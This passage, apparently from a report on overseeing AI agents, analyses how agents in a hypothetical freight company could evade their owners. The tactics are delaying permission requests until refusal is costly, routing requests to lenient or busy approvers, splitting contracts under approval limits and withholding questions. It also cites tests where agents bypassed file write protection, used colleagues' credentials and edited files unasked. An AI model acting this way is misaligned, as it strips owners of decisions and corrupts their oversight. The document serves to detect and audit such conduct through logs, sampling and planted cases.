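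The question in week 4 isn't strictly an escalation, because the agents have already acted. A count based on the message log will probably include it anyway, because it is a request for permission sent before the work is finished. In 66 of Zhang and colleagues' AuthorizationBench runs, the agent consulted the user only when it finished the task or afterwards.

An evasive agent can do better by asking late than by never asking. In the earlier withholding example, the agent gained 100 from an action, lost 2 by asking, and expected to lose 40 if it acted without asking. Suppose it now believes that H is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In week 1 there is a 90% chance that the owners would refuse, so asking is worth 8, while keeping quiet is worth 60. In week 4 the chance of refusal is 40%, and asking is still worth only 58. If the stopping cost keeps rising at the same pace, asking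 is worth about 75 in week 5, so the agent asks then.

This assumes that nobody notices the work earlier and that the owners don't penalize late questions. Penalizing them might make matters worse. A late question always reveals the delay, but in this example the owners discover an action the agent never asked about only 20% of the time. If the penalty were the same in both cases, the agent would go back to not asking.

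A deadline can make it harder for the owners to refuse a request, even if the agents have done no work yet. Suppose a contract with a shipper comes up for renewal on Friday, and the owners would need a week to find another shipper. If the agents ask about the renewal two weeks ahead, the owners can refuse and still have time to find a replacement, but if the agents ask on Thursday, a refusal leaves the owners with idle trucks. Checking whether the agents started work before asking would not detect this kind of delay.

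A question close to a deadline also leaves less time to investigate. Suppose a plan's harm is equally likely to be 0 or 100, stopping the plan would lose the owners 60, and they need three days to find out which harm to expect. If the question arrives at least three days before the deadline, they stop the plan only when it is harmful and lose 30 on average. If it arrives later, they approve the plan, because its expected harm of 50 is less than the 60 they would lose by stopping it, and they lose 50 on average.

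### How federal agencies announce their plans

American federal agencies have to list the rules they plan to issue in the Unified Agenda, a public document that appears twice a year. Congress and interest groups can then object while a rule is still easy to change. Changing course becomes much harder on the day the agency formally proposes the rule, because courts require the final version to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. An agency that wants to change its central choices may have to withdraw the proposal and start again. Agencies risk little by leaving a rule out of the Agenda, since courts will not strike it down for that reason.

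Nou and Stiglitz (2016), in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, tested whether agencies leave rules out of the Unified Agenda when they expect opposition. They matched 65,833 proposed rules from 1983 to 2014 with Agenda entries and found that agencies had listed only about 28% in advance. That figure alone is weak evidence of evasion, because about 14% of the proposals were orders to correct unsafe aircraft parts and many others were minor too. Agencies had listed about 70% of the rules classed as significant for White House review, close to the three quarters that the Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda* reports for 2008. Emergencies, poor management and the six-month gap between editions could explain many of the omissions.

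The stronger evidence is that agencies listed fewer rules when Congress was more hostile. The share of proposals they had listed fell by about 4 percentage points when the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber, and by about 7 points for proposals of more than 5,000 words. Independent agencies, over which the president has less control, showed no clear change. In 1994, Republicans unexpectedly won the House six days before the fall Agenda came out, and the share listed immediately dropped by about 7 points, from around 30%. Agencies could not have written new rules in six days, but they could have removed entries from the list. No similar drop followed midterm elections that left control of Congress unchanged.

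Nou and Stiglitz acknowledge that the president, rather than the agencies, may have chosen what to omit, and that some agencies may have changed their rules to suit the new Congress. They found no sign that agencies hid rules from a president who disagreed with them, perhaps because the White House has other ways to find out. Agencies also don't need Congress's approval to propose a rule, so a notice in the Agenda isn't a permission request.

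Individual cases are hard to interpret. In March 2013 the Department of Agriculture proposed new country-of-origin labels for meat, which it estimated would affect over 7,000 firms. It had not listed the rule in the Agenda, and it issued the final version in May, with no material change, two months before the spring Agenda appeared. But the department was responding to an adverse ruling by the World Trade Organization, so it may have been in a hurry. Owners of an AI-run organization will also learn more by comparing groups of questions than by examining one late question. Emergencies and poor management may delay questions of every kind, but they would not obviously explain why the questions that owners would say no to came later than the rest.

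### Good reasons for asking late

An agent may also ask late because it is trying to save its principals trouble. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human. Each agent is missing a fact it needs for its task, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can either search existing records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the human a question and carry on while it waits. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the fact first, it withdraws the question.

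The best policy minimizes the total of four costs: w for each period in which a task remains unfinished, c for each search, κ for each question that interrupts the human, and η for each answer. Whether another search is worthwhile depends on how many have failed. Suppose the records contain the fact with probability p and, if they do, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

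pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p at 60% and α at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success and the fifth only about 4%. An agent with nothing else to do should therefore search until a set number of searches have failed, and then ask. In an example from Wang and colleagues with these probabilities, w and η are 1, c is 0.1, and the human is available half the time. The agent should ask at once if κ is at most 1.5, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after six if κ is 60. So an agent that puts a very high value on its principals' attention may take a long time to ask even if it isn't trying to avoid anything.

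Having other work to do is usually a reason for an agent to ask sooner, so it is a poor excuse for a late question. Suppose the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact, one search is enough to find out, and κ is 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. With one unit of independent work left, it should ask immediately and do that work while the human answers, or search if the human is away. The human then answers 75% of the time instead of 50%. This reversal occurs only when search is neither very promising nor hopeless. But when Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

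A delay that looks wrong for one task can be right for the whole group. In another example, task A is urgent, and its missing fact has a 75% chance of being in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its missing fact has a 10% chance of being there. If these are the only tasks, the human should answer A's question first. If there is also a task C that only the human can resolve, the human should answer B's question first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the human free for C.

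Wang and colleagues propose a policy that coordinates questions by calculating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's costs averaged 0.07% above the minimum and were 18% to 31% below those of three simple rules. One of these rules was to always ask, and another was to search once and then ask.

The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol agents carry out purchasing tasks in sets of four, with the policy determining when each agent searched or asked the human. When searches were expensive and the human was available a quarter of the time, the agents asked 3.0 questions per set, compared with 4.0 under a policy that ignored the other agents' needs. Costs were 11.2% lower on average, but the difference varied widely and there were only ten sets. When searches were still expensive but the human was always available, the two policies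 led to the same choices. A faithful organization may therefore ask a quarter fewer questions just because its principals are busy.

The experiment tested when agents should ask, but the agents did not choose the timing. The model also covers only requests for information. The human never refuses anything, and the agents never act on a guess or start work that depends on the missing fact. The freight company's agents did start dependent work, because everything they did to bring in the new subcontractor depended on the owners' approval. What an agent does while it waits is therefore better evidence of drift than how long it waits.

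### Waiting for an easier approver

Agents can also wait for an approver who is unlikely to object. Suppose two of the freight company's owners, a brother and a sister, share the job of answering questions. The sister refuses 40% of proposals to drop a customer, and the brother refuses 10%. If the agents split 20 such proposals evenly between the two owners, the owners refuse 5. If the agents hold all 20 until the brother is on duty, he refuses 2, even though the agents ask the same number of questions.

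An absent or overloaded approver can be as useful as a lenient one to AI agents that want a doubtful proposal approved. If the owners have agreed that silence for 24 hours counts as consent, a request sent on the first day of their vacation is approved without review. An owner who gets thirty requests in an afternoon has little time to examine any of them, so a doubtful one is more likely to be approved then than on a quiet morning.

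Potter's *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* suggests that federal agencies also wait for easier overseers. She studied more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus using event history analysis, a statistical method for explaining how long things take. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency. Potter argues that agencies delay rules in the hope that the political climate will improve, and rush to finish them when it is favorable. A Cato Institute review of her later book reports that agencies eventually finalized about 84% of the proposals in her data, which cover 1995 to 2014.

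Potter finds that the complexity of the rules does not explain the delays. In *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, however, Mills (2019) found that economically significant rules took less time when agencies closely involved more types of personnel. If agencies assign such teams mainly to rules that their overseers favor, staffing could explain part of the pattern.

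Hostile overseers don't always slow an agency down. *Writing the Rules of the Game* (Potter, 2014) gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency after Republicans won the House in 2010. Its administrator had to testify there twelve times in the first year, but the agency still issued more than 150 significant rules during that Congress, about as many as in earlier ones.

An agency that delays a rule has not yet imposed it. Likewise, AI agents that hold back an action until the brother returns do less harm than agents that act first and ask later. But they still deprive the sister of a decision she would have made differently, which defeats the purpose of the rota if the owners set it up to give both of them a say.

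### Splitting a matter into smaller parts

Suppose the freight company's agents may sign contracts worth up to $10,000 without asking. They want four months of cold storage for $36,000, which would need approval. If they sign four monthly contracts of $9,000 instead, none of them needs approval. In a month when the agents would have asked 60 questions in 10,000 decisions, they would instead ask 59 in 10,003, and the escalation rate would fall from 0.60% to 0.59%.

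Public officials have a similar opportunity, because many procurement rules require open competition only for contracts above a certain value. If officials deliberately keep contracts below that threshold, unusually many will fall just under it and unusually few just over it. Economists call this pattern bunching.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, looked for bunching after a Czech reform that let public bodies preselect potential contractors below newly defined thresholds. Contract values bunched just below the new thresholds in construction and services and, to a lesser degree, in goods. Values could also cluster there for other reasons, such as buyers liking round budgets, so the working-paper version, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, compares the distribution of values before and after the reform. A preference for round budgets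 would have produced the same clusters before the reform.

Bunching is often concentrated in a few places. In European Union data, Tas (2019) found that 10% to 13% of the authorities examined had a high probability of bunching their cost estimates below thresholds. FREE Policy Briefs (2015) attributed most of the bunching in Swedish supplies and services contracts to central administrations in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö. It also found that bunching in Italian construction contracts varied with the type of administration. If only one department of an AI-run organization splits its contracts, a test that pools all the contracts may miss it.

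Tas also found that contracts below the threshold cost 18% to 28% more on average when the authority had a higher probability of bunching. Part of that difference could arise because badly run authorities both bunch and overpay. Bunching may even have benefits. Italy has some of the strictest procurement rules in the world, and a column on VoxEU suggests that getting around them might improve the quality of procurement as well as increase abuse. Agents may also split contracts with good intentions if a $10,000 limit holds up every routine purchase. But by splitting contracts instead of asking the owners to raise the limit, they take that decision away from the owners.

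A cluster of values below a limit also doesn't show whether an agent split contracts, understated their cost, or actually bought less. An agent that cuts a $10,400 order to $9,900 by leaving out something unnecessary is respecting the limit, and owners may have set the limit partly to encourage such savings.

### Measuring the timing

Owners can measure each of these patterns, but each measurement can have innocent causes, so they should read the results alongside other indicators.

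The time between recognizing a question and asking it is hard to measure because someone has to determine when the agent recognized it. The agent's notes may record that moment, but an agent that wants to hide a delay can leave it out. It is safer to measure from when the agent first opened the document that raised the question. In a faithful organization, failed searches and absent approvers cause most delays.

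The delays should also be about equally long for questions the owners would probably refuse and those they would probably approve, after allowing for the research each one needed. Someone other than the agents should predict the owners' answers from the facts available at the start. The actual answers are a poor guide, because a successful delay turns what would have been a refusal into an approval.

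Owners can check how much can still be undone when an agent asks a question by comparing the stopping cost at that point with the cost when the agent recognized the question. In the subcontractor example, it rose by 50. In a faithful organization, the agents' own commitments would add almost nothing to the stopping cost, though outside events such as a port strike could still raise it. Owners can also take a sample of late approvals, reconstruct the facts as they stood at the start, and show them to an owner who didn't answer the original question. If that owner would have refused many of the requests, the delays changed the outcome, whatever the agents intended.

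How the number of questions changes with the approver's workload depends on the type of question. A faithful organization would send fewer information requests when its principals are busy, because its agents would search longer. In Wang and colleagues' first example, an agent that has already asked should keep searching until five searches have failed if the human is available 50% of the time, and until seven have failed if the human is available only 10% of the time. Owners may also have ordered the reduction. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable's customer-service agents follow escalation rules whose thresholds can change when staffing is tight.

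Busy principals are a weaker reason for agents to request permission less often, because agents can find a permission in the records only if the principals have already given it. Faithful agents might send urgent requests first, but requests likely to be refused should not cluster in busy hours or on a lenient owner's shifts. A port strike can fill the owners' inbox and raise awkward questions at the same time, so the owners should compare the timing of likely refusals with that of likely approvals from the same week. They can also assign each request to an owner at random after the agents submit it. If refusals then become more common, the agents had probably been choosing who reviewed their requests.

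To check for bunching, owners can count the contracts just below and just above a limit. If nobody is adjusting contract values to stay under the limit, the two counts should be similar, with slightly more below it if small contracts are more common. If 50 contracts are within $1,000 of the limit and each is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that at least 40 fall below it is about 1 in 84,000. With only 10 contracts, the chance that at least 8 fall below it is about 1 in 18, so a small organization may need to combine several months of data.

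Owners can also change the limit and see whether the cluster of contract values moves with it. In a faithful organization, the values would mostly stay the same. To detect splitting directly, owners can add up contracts that serve the same purpose or go to the same supplier within a few weeks. If the total exceeds the limit, faithful agents would have asked about the whole purchase before signing the first contract, unless they could not have foreseen the later ones.

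## Auditing novel cases that were never escalated

A late question at least reaches the principals. To learn about the questions that never reach them, somebody has to go through decisions the agents made alone, pick out the ones that were open, and find out what the principals would have wanted. An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. The software around the agents records every decision as it happens, in a log that the agents cannot edit.
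2. At the end of the month, auditors draw a random sample of the decisions that the agents did not escalate, plus a heavier sample of those with high stakes.
3. Someone other than the agents judges which of the sampled cases were novel, given the instructions and answers that existed at the time.
4. The auditors write up each novel case as it stood just before the agents decided, leaving out what they did and how it turned out.
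5. The principals answer two questions about each case: should the agents have asked us, and what would we have said?
6. The auditors compare the principals' answers with what the agents did.

| Principals' answers | Agents acted | Agents held back |
|---|---|---|
| Should have asked; we would have said yes | Missed question, but no unwanted action | Lost opportunity |
| Should have asked; we would have said no | Would-be refusal | Missed question, but a correct guess |
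| No need to ask; we would have said yes | Proper use of authority | Excessive caution |
| No need to ask; we had already ruled it out | Breach of an instruction | Obedience |

### What the answered questions leave out

Agents choose which questions to escalate, so reviewing only those questions may not show how they handle the rest. Principals might still prefer such a review, since they already know the answers. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this kind of selection the selective labels problem in 2017, with bail as an example. A court finds out whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a jailed one would have. If judges jail the defendants who seem most likely to flee, the record of the released ones is a poor guide to how the others would have behaved.

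In the earlier example of an agent that withholds questions, the principals refused 19% of the questions they received and would have refused 69% of the ones it withheld. Ten more years of received questions would only give them a more precise estimate of the 19%. An AI model trained on their past answers would also lack information about the withheld questions, because its training data would include no case with more than a 38% chance of refusal. A random sample avoids this problem because chance decides which cases the principals see.

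Looking only at decisions that ended badly is also selective. Many hospitals have an emergency team that staff should call when a patient's vital signs cross set limits. Staff chart those signs whether or not they call the team, so researchers can count the missed calls. In the MERIT trial, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, 12 of 23 Australian hospitals introduced such a team. Staff in those hospitals called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 times in the others. Yet they had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care.

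So a hospital can make many more calls than its neighbors and still fail to make most of the calls it should for its sickest patients. But the 30% figure covers only patients who got worse. Staff may have called more or less often for patients who met the criteria and recovered. To find out, researchers would need a sample of patients chosen regardless of outcome.

### A log the agents cannot edit

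An agent that writes its own log can leave out awkward decisions. The software that carries out the agents' actions should therefore record them, and each entry should include the time, the action, the documents the agent had opened and the instructions in force. The log will still miss some decisions, such as a promise to a customer in the middle of a long email. Auditors can estimate how many by checking whether records kept by others, such as bank statements and carriers' invoices, have matching log entries. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen invoices match no entry, the log is probably missing about 5% of such transactions, and no sample drawn from it will contain them.

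The auditors also have to decide what counts as one decision. Agents can split a large purchase into contracts that each look routine, so the auditors should group related contracts before sampling. Decisions to do nothing may leave no record. To find these, the auditors can start from events that required a decision, such as a port strike or a customer's complaint, and check what the agents did about each.

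A complete log can be too long to use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. In such systems, the records are also scattered across plans, tool calls and memory. A person or model has to condense them into a case that an owner can read in a few minutes, and can easily leave out the detail that made the case novel.

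The agents shouldn't write this summary themselves. Passi and Singh warn that a model's explanation of its own steps can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend that companies using agents require independent review and access to the relevant records after an incident.

### What a sample of 300 can detect

In month 12, the freight company's agents make 9,940 decisions without escalating them. In history A, where novel cases have become rarer, 40 of those decisions are novel cases. In history B, where the agents escalate a smaller share of novel cases, 340 are. A random sample of 300 of these decisions should contain about 1.2 novel cases in history A (300 × 40 ÷ 9,940) and 10.3 in history B (300 × 340 ÷ 9,940).

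The actual number will vary by chance, so the owners need a cut-off. If the expected number is λ, the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for rare events, gives the probability of finding exactly k cases as

e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of error for each cut-off:

| Owners investigate if the sample contains at least | False alarm in history A | Missed warning in history B |
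|---|---|---|
| 3 unasked novel cases | 12% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 11% |

A cut-off of five thus gives a false alarm about 1% of the time in history A and misses history B about 2.5% of the time. With a sample of only 100, even the best cut-off, two, gives a false alarm 6% of the time in history A and misses history B 15% of the time.

These error rates apply only to the two histories, and a real organization may fall between them. If 150 novel cases were never escalated, a sample of 300 would contain 4.5 of them on average, and the owners would investigate slightly less than half the time. They would do better to estimate the number of unescalated novel cases and combine several months of samples than to rely on a single month's pass-or-fail result.

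Even a sample with no unasked novel cases leaves some doubt. By the rule of three, if none of n randomly chosen cases has some feature, the 95% upper limit on its true frequency is about 3 ÷ n. For a sample of 300, the limit is 1%, or about 99 of the 9,940 decisions. The rule works because, if 1% of decisions had the feature, a sample of 300 would contain none of them with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none is therefore strong evidence against history B, but there could still be more than twice as many unasked novel cases as in history A.

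Would-be refusals are harder to count because they are rarer. If there are 34, as assumed earlier for history B, a sample of 300 contains one on average and has a 36% chance of containing none. If there are 154, as in the version where the agents withhold the questions they most expect the owners to refuse, the sample would contain four or five.

A random sample is also likely to miss the few decisions that could ruin the company. If 200 of the 9,940 decisions involve high stakes, a random sample of 300 would include only about six of them, so the auditors should also review, say, 100 of the 200 separately. Pooling the two samples would distort the overall estimate because high-stakes decisions would be overrepresented. Suppose the auditors find 2 novel cases that were never escalated in the random sample and 10 in the high-stakes sample. Pooling gives 12 in 400, or 3%, which implies about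 298 such cases in the whole month, while the random sample alone implies about 66. The high-stakes sample implies that about 20 of those 200 decisions should have been escalated, which may be the more important figure.

Heavier sampling may also change what the agents do. The withholding agent in the earlier example faced a 20% chance that somebody would discover an action it hadn't asked about. If auditors review half of all high-stakes decisions and always recognize a missing question, that chance rises to 60% for those decisions. Acting without asking then becomes a losing choice for the agent, if it expects a penalty for every unasked action. A 3% sample of ordinary decisions raises the chance by only about two points, so auditors can use it to measure withholding without discouraging it much.

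### Deciding which cases were novel

Someone has to read all 300 sampled decisions to find the few that were novel. Because most are routine, even a low error rate can distort the count. Suppose a reviewer recognizes every novel case but wrongly labels 2% of ordinary decisions as novel. In history A, the sample would then yield an average of 1.2 real cases and 6.0 false ones. With a cut-off of five, the owners would raise a false alarm 84% of the time.

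A second reviewer can check everything the first one flags. If the second also errs on 2% of ordinary decisions, and its errors are independent of the first reviewer's, the average number of false cases drops from 6.0 to 0.12. But the errors probably won't be independent, because both reviewers will struggle with the same vague instructions. The three annotators of DelegationBench agreed only moderately on whether an agent should act or hold back. Owners can help by using past answers to write down examples of cases that are and aren't open.

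The owners may want to use an AI model for the first reading, since reviewing 300 decisions every month is a lot of work. This is risky if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agents. Suppose it recognizes a case as novel only when the agents did:

| Month 12 | Unasked novel cases | Cases this reviewer could recognize | Expected number it finds in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 40 | 20 | 0.6 |
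| History B: cases missed | 340 | 20 | 0.6 |
| History B: questions withheld | 340 | 260 | 7.8 |

Such a reviewer would usually detect agents that withhold questions, because if the agents recognized that a case was novel, the reviewer usually would too. But it could not distinguish an organization that has stopped noticing novel cases from a healthy one. A model from another family may have different blind spots, but the owners should test this by having people read a random sample of the decisions it cleared, and by adding known novel cases to the ones it reviews to measure how many it misses.

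### How nuclear plants record decisions not to ask

American nuclear plants have long kept records of the changes they make without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The federal rule *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) allows a plant to make certain changes to its equipment and procedures without the commission's approval. The plant needs approval in advance if a change would alter the technical specifications in its license or meets any of eight criteria, which include making a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent and creating the possibility of a new type.

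When a plant operator makes a change without NRC approval, it must explain in writing why it didn't need approval. It must keep records of equipment changes until the plant's license ends and records of procedural changes for five years, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC therefore has a list of cases that weren't escalated, which the freight company's owners lack.

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016), each reactor goes through about 475 screenings a year, which are short reviews of whether a change could affect safety functions. About five of them lead to a full evaluation against the eight criteria. The NRC's staff estimated that these criteria alone lead to about one request for approval per site every ten years. For a site with one reactor, that is one request in roughly 4,750 screenings. An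 escalation rate of 0.02% can be normal where the rules are detailed and most changes are minor.

Under the NRC's *Evaluations of Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2016), inspectors then reviewed 18 to 37 decisions per site every three years, including cases where the plant had decided no full evaluation was necessary. A single reactor produces about 1,440 screenings and evaluations in that time, so inspectors saw 1% to 3% of them. They chose cases for safety significance, risk and complexity, which is a sensible way to find serious errors but can't provide an error rate for all decisions. Even if they had chosen 18 cases at random and found no errors, the true error rate could have been as high as 15%.

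The results appear in NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019):

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases inspected | 797 | 658 | 680 | 780 | 461 |
| Findings | 22 | 11 | 29 | 26 | 6 |
| Findings per case inspected | 2.8% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Inspection hours per case | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

None of the findings rose above the lowest severity level. Before 2017, the inspections also covered permanent modifications to plants, so some of the findings may be unrelated to whether a plant should have asked for approval.

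The NRC's regional staff blamed the 2017 drop on shorter inspections, which the agency had just cut from two weeks to one. The change in what the inspections covered may have contributed too. In 2016, the rate ranged from 0.7% in one region to 4.9% in another, and it isn't clear whether the plants or the inspectors differed. So an audit's rate of findings can fall for reasons unrelated to good conduct, just as an escalation rate can. Owners should record who the auditors were and how many hours they spent, and occasionally have a second team repeat part of the audit.

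Oversight of these decisions has since weakened. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that headquarters would stop reviewing the plants' summaries from October 2016 because managers considered the inspections sufficient. The shorter inspections began three months later. NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) set a minimum of seven such cases per site every four years. NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), in force since July 2026, sets no fixed number, but inspectors can request a list of every screening and evaluation from the past four years.

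The 2026 procedure allows about five hours per case. At that pace, the freight company's sample of 300 would take about 1,500 hours a month. The auditors could instead first read each decision for three minutes, which would take 15 hours in total. They could then reserve the five-hour review for the few cases that look novel.

American medical device manufacturers face a similar decision when they change a product that is already on the market, because they may need to submit a new premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law firm WSGR's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)* points out that a submission can be costly and slow, but that selling a changed device without a clearance it needs can lead to recalls and prosecution.

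FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* gives manufacturers flowcharts for the decision and has an appendix on documentation. A note from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, explains that the October 2017 guidance also recommends how to document the decision whether to submit. As with the nuclear rule, the company that benefits from not asking also writes the justification. An auditor can start from that record but still has to judge independently whether the reasons are sound.

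### San Onofre and the problem of hindsight

One nuclear case shows how hard it can be to judge afterwards whether a company should have asked its regulator for approval. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) describes how Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors in 2010 and 2011. The company asked the NRC to approve some related changes to its technical specifications, but concluded that the replacement itself didn't need approval. NRC inspectors reviewed that reasoning in 2009 and found no problem. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and the company found unexpected wear in more than 100 others. In June 2013 it announced the permanent closure of both reactors.

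The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) then examined whether the company needed approval for the replacement and whether the NRC could have identified the problem if it had reviewed a request. The audit described here addresses almost the same two questions.

Officials disagreed about whether the company had needed approval. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that a former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that the company should have requested it. In a report quoted in The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*, the inspector general found "no assurance" that the 2009 inspection had reached the correct conclusion. The inspector general also noted that the company had changed at least 14 calculation methods without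 mentioning them in its screening, and criticized the 2012 inspection team for not documenting whether approval had been necessary. Dapas and colleagues, themselves senior NRC managers, maintained that the company's conclusion was consistent with the rule.

On the second question, Dapas and colleagues argue that the wear came from an unrecognized design error, so the company's evaluation could not have accounted for it. Anyone judging the decision today knows about the leak. A reviewer who saw only the 2009 file might still have objected to the missing calculations, but would not have been looking for the cause of a leak.

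The freight company's auditors can limit hindsight by fixing a cut-off time for each case and removing everything that arrived later, including later instructions from the owners. They should hide good outcomes as well as bad ones, because an owner who knows that a risky deal made money may say that the agents had no need to ask. Similarly, in the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent that had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and the result happened to be close enough to pass the test. The researchers noticed only when they examined the agent's method.

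The auditors should hide the agents' action too, because owners may be reluctant to criticize something they would have to explain to a customer. They should also mix in some decisions that the reviewer considered routine. Otherwise the owners will learn that every case they see is suspicious, and they won't be able to correct a reviewer who defines novelty too narrowly.

When there are several owners, each should answer separately before they discuss a case. If their answers differ, the agents could hardly have known the answer, which is a reason to think they should have asked. To estimate how many cases would have been refused, auditors can use the answer of the owner who was on duty at the time, since that owner would have received the question. Auditors should report disagreements separately, because a majority vote would hide them.

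Owners can also disagree with their own earlier answers. To measure this, the auditors can include old cases that the agents did escalate and compare the owners' new answers with the originals. Suppose the owners would really have refused 10% of the cases that were never escalated, but in the audit they reverse one answer in ten at random. The measured refusal rate will be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%, almost twice the true figure. If the auditors can estimate the reversal rate from the old cases, they can correct for it.

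### Planted cases

An audit of past decisions can cover only the cases that happened to arise. Auditors can also plant cases by putting agents in a situation that the owners have already judged to be novel and checking whether the agents escalate it. But this works only if the agents can't tell it is a test.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, try to make tests more realistic by starting from real work. They took 100 recorded sessions of people using a coding agent and cut each one off partway through. An auditor model then continued the session, simulating both the user and the computer's responses, and steered it toward one of three situations. A judge model read the whole session but scored only what the tested agent did after the cut. They ran 900 audits across three tested models.

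To measure realism, Lim and Neo had a model compare transcripts with other real sessions and choose the more realistic of each pair. It chose the audits 42% of the time and the original sessions 43% of the time, but chose audits that a model had invented from scratch only 29% of the time. The first two figures come from only ten sessions, with nine audits each. In the full set of 900, the tested models wrote in five cases that they might be in a test and never stated that they were. A model could also suspect a test without writing it down.

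The models behaved very differently from one situation to another:

| What the agent did | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a colleague's credentials | 1% | 6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Got around the write protection on a file | 87% | 94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Edited files when the user had only asked questions | 6% | 31% | Kimi K3 |

The agents may have changed protected files so often only because nobody had told them whether the protection was deliberate. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written rule against changing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never changed them, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. The first two models had the problem only when their instructions didn't cover the case, which is when an agent should ask. Owners who had tested only whether these two models obey written rules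 would have missed it.

The 1% to 6% rates in the table understate how often agents misused a colleague's credentials when they had the chance, because in some of the credential audits the agent never came across the credentials. The auditor and the judge were both DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is related to one of the tested models, and this may have affected that model's scores.

Lim and Neo also had a person check 30 of the audits without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person agreed with the judge in all 18 cases about credentials and protected files where the transcript was clear enough to decide, but in only 7 of the 10 cases about editing files. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the person didn't count as a violation. Lim and Neo kept the stricter definition because their written criteria covered any edit. By the person's standard, only about 55%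 of the file-editing violations the judge reported would count.

These audits measured whether agents overstepped, so an agent that asked for permission and one that quietly gave up would both have passed. The freight company's auditors would also need to record the questions agents asked. They could start from real correspondence about an old shipment and add a new complication, such as a customs hold that no instruction covers. The agents would have to work with simulated carriers and payments so that their actions had no real effects.

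Testing agents with planted cases takes a much smaller sample than auditing past decisions, because every planted case is novel. Given 20 planted cases, agents that ask about 60% of novel cases, as in history A, would ask about 12 on average, while agents that ask about 15%, as in history B, would ask about 3. If the owners treated fewer than eight questions as a warning, they would get a false alarm 2% of the time in history A and no warning 0.6% of the time in history B. In history B, this test is more reliable than the audit with a cut-off of five, and it uses a fifteenth as many cases.

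But those figures assume that the planted cases are as easy to recognize, and as tempting to handle alone, as the real ones. If the auditors write obviously strange cases, the agents may ask about nearly all of them and still fail to ask about a small change in an ordinary contract. The auditors can guard against this by basing some planted cases on real ones from the random sample that the agents didn't ask about, with the names and details changed.

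## Telling competence from evasion with several indicators

An audit can show that agents decide novel cases without asking, but not why. The agents may have stopped noticing such cases after a change of model, or a manager agent may be answering on the owners' behalf. Each possible cause also affects other things that owners can measure. The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause alone, although several may operate at once.

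| Explanation | Escalation rate on novel cases | Approval rate of questions asked | Would-be refusals among unasked actions | Timing | Response when asking becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Steady | Rises or falls | Rarer than refusals among questions | Gradual decline | More questions about close cases |
| Change of model or tools | Falls | Rises or falls | About as common as refusals among questions | Sudden drop on a known date | Depends on the model |
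| Overloaded approvers | Falls | Rises | Somewhat more common than before | Drop in busy weeks, then recovery | Questions return |
| Questions stopped at other agents | Falls for owners, steady among agents | Rises or falls | Depends on what the other agents allow | Drop when a layer is added | No change unless agents can reach the owners directly |
| Evasion | Falls | Rises | More common than refusals among questions | Likely refusals come late or never | Almost no change |

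The escalation rate on novel cases separates learning from the other explanations for a falling overall rate. As agents learn, fewer cases are novel to them, so they escalate less often overall, but they still escalate the same share of novel cases. If that share falls, learning can't be the whole explanation.

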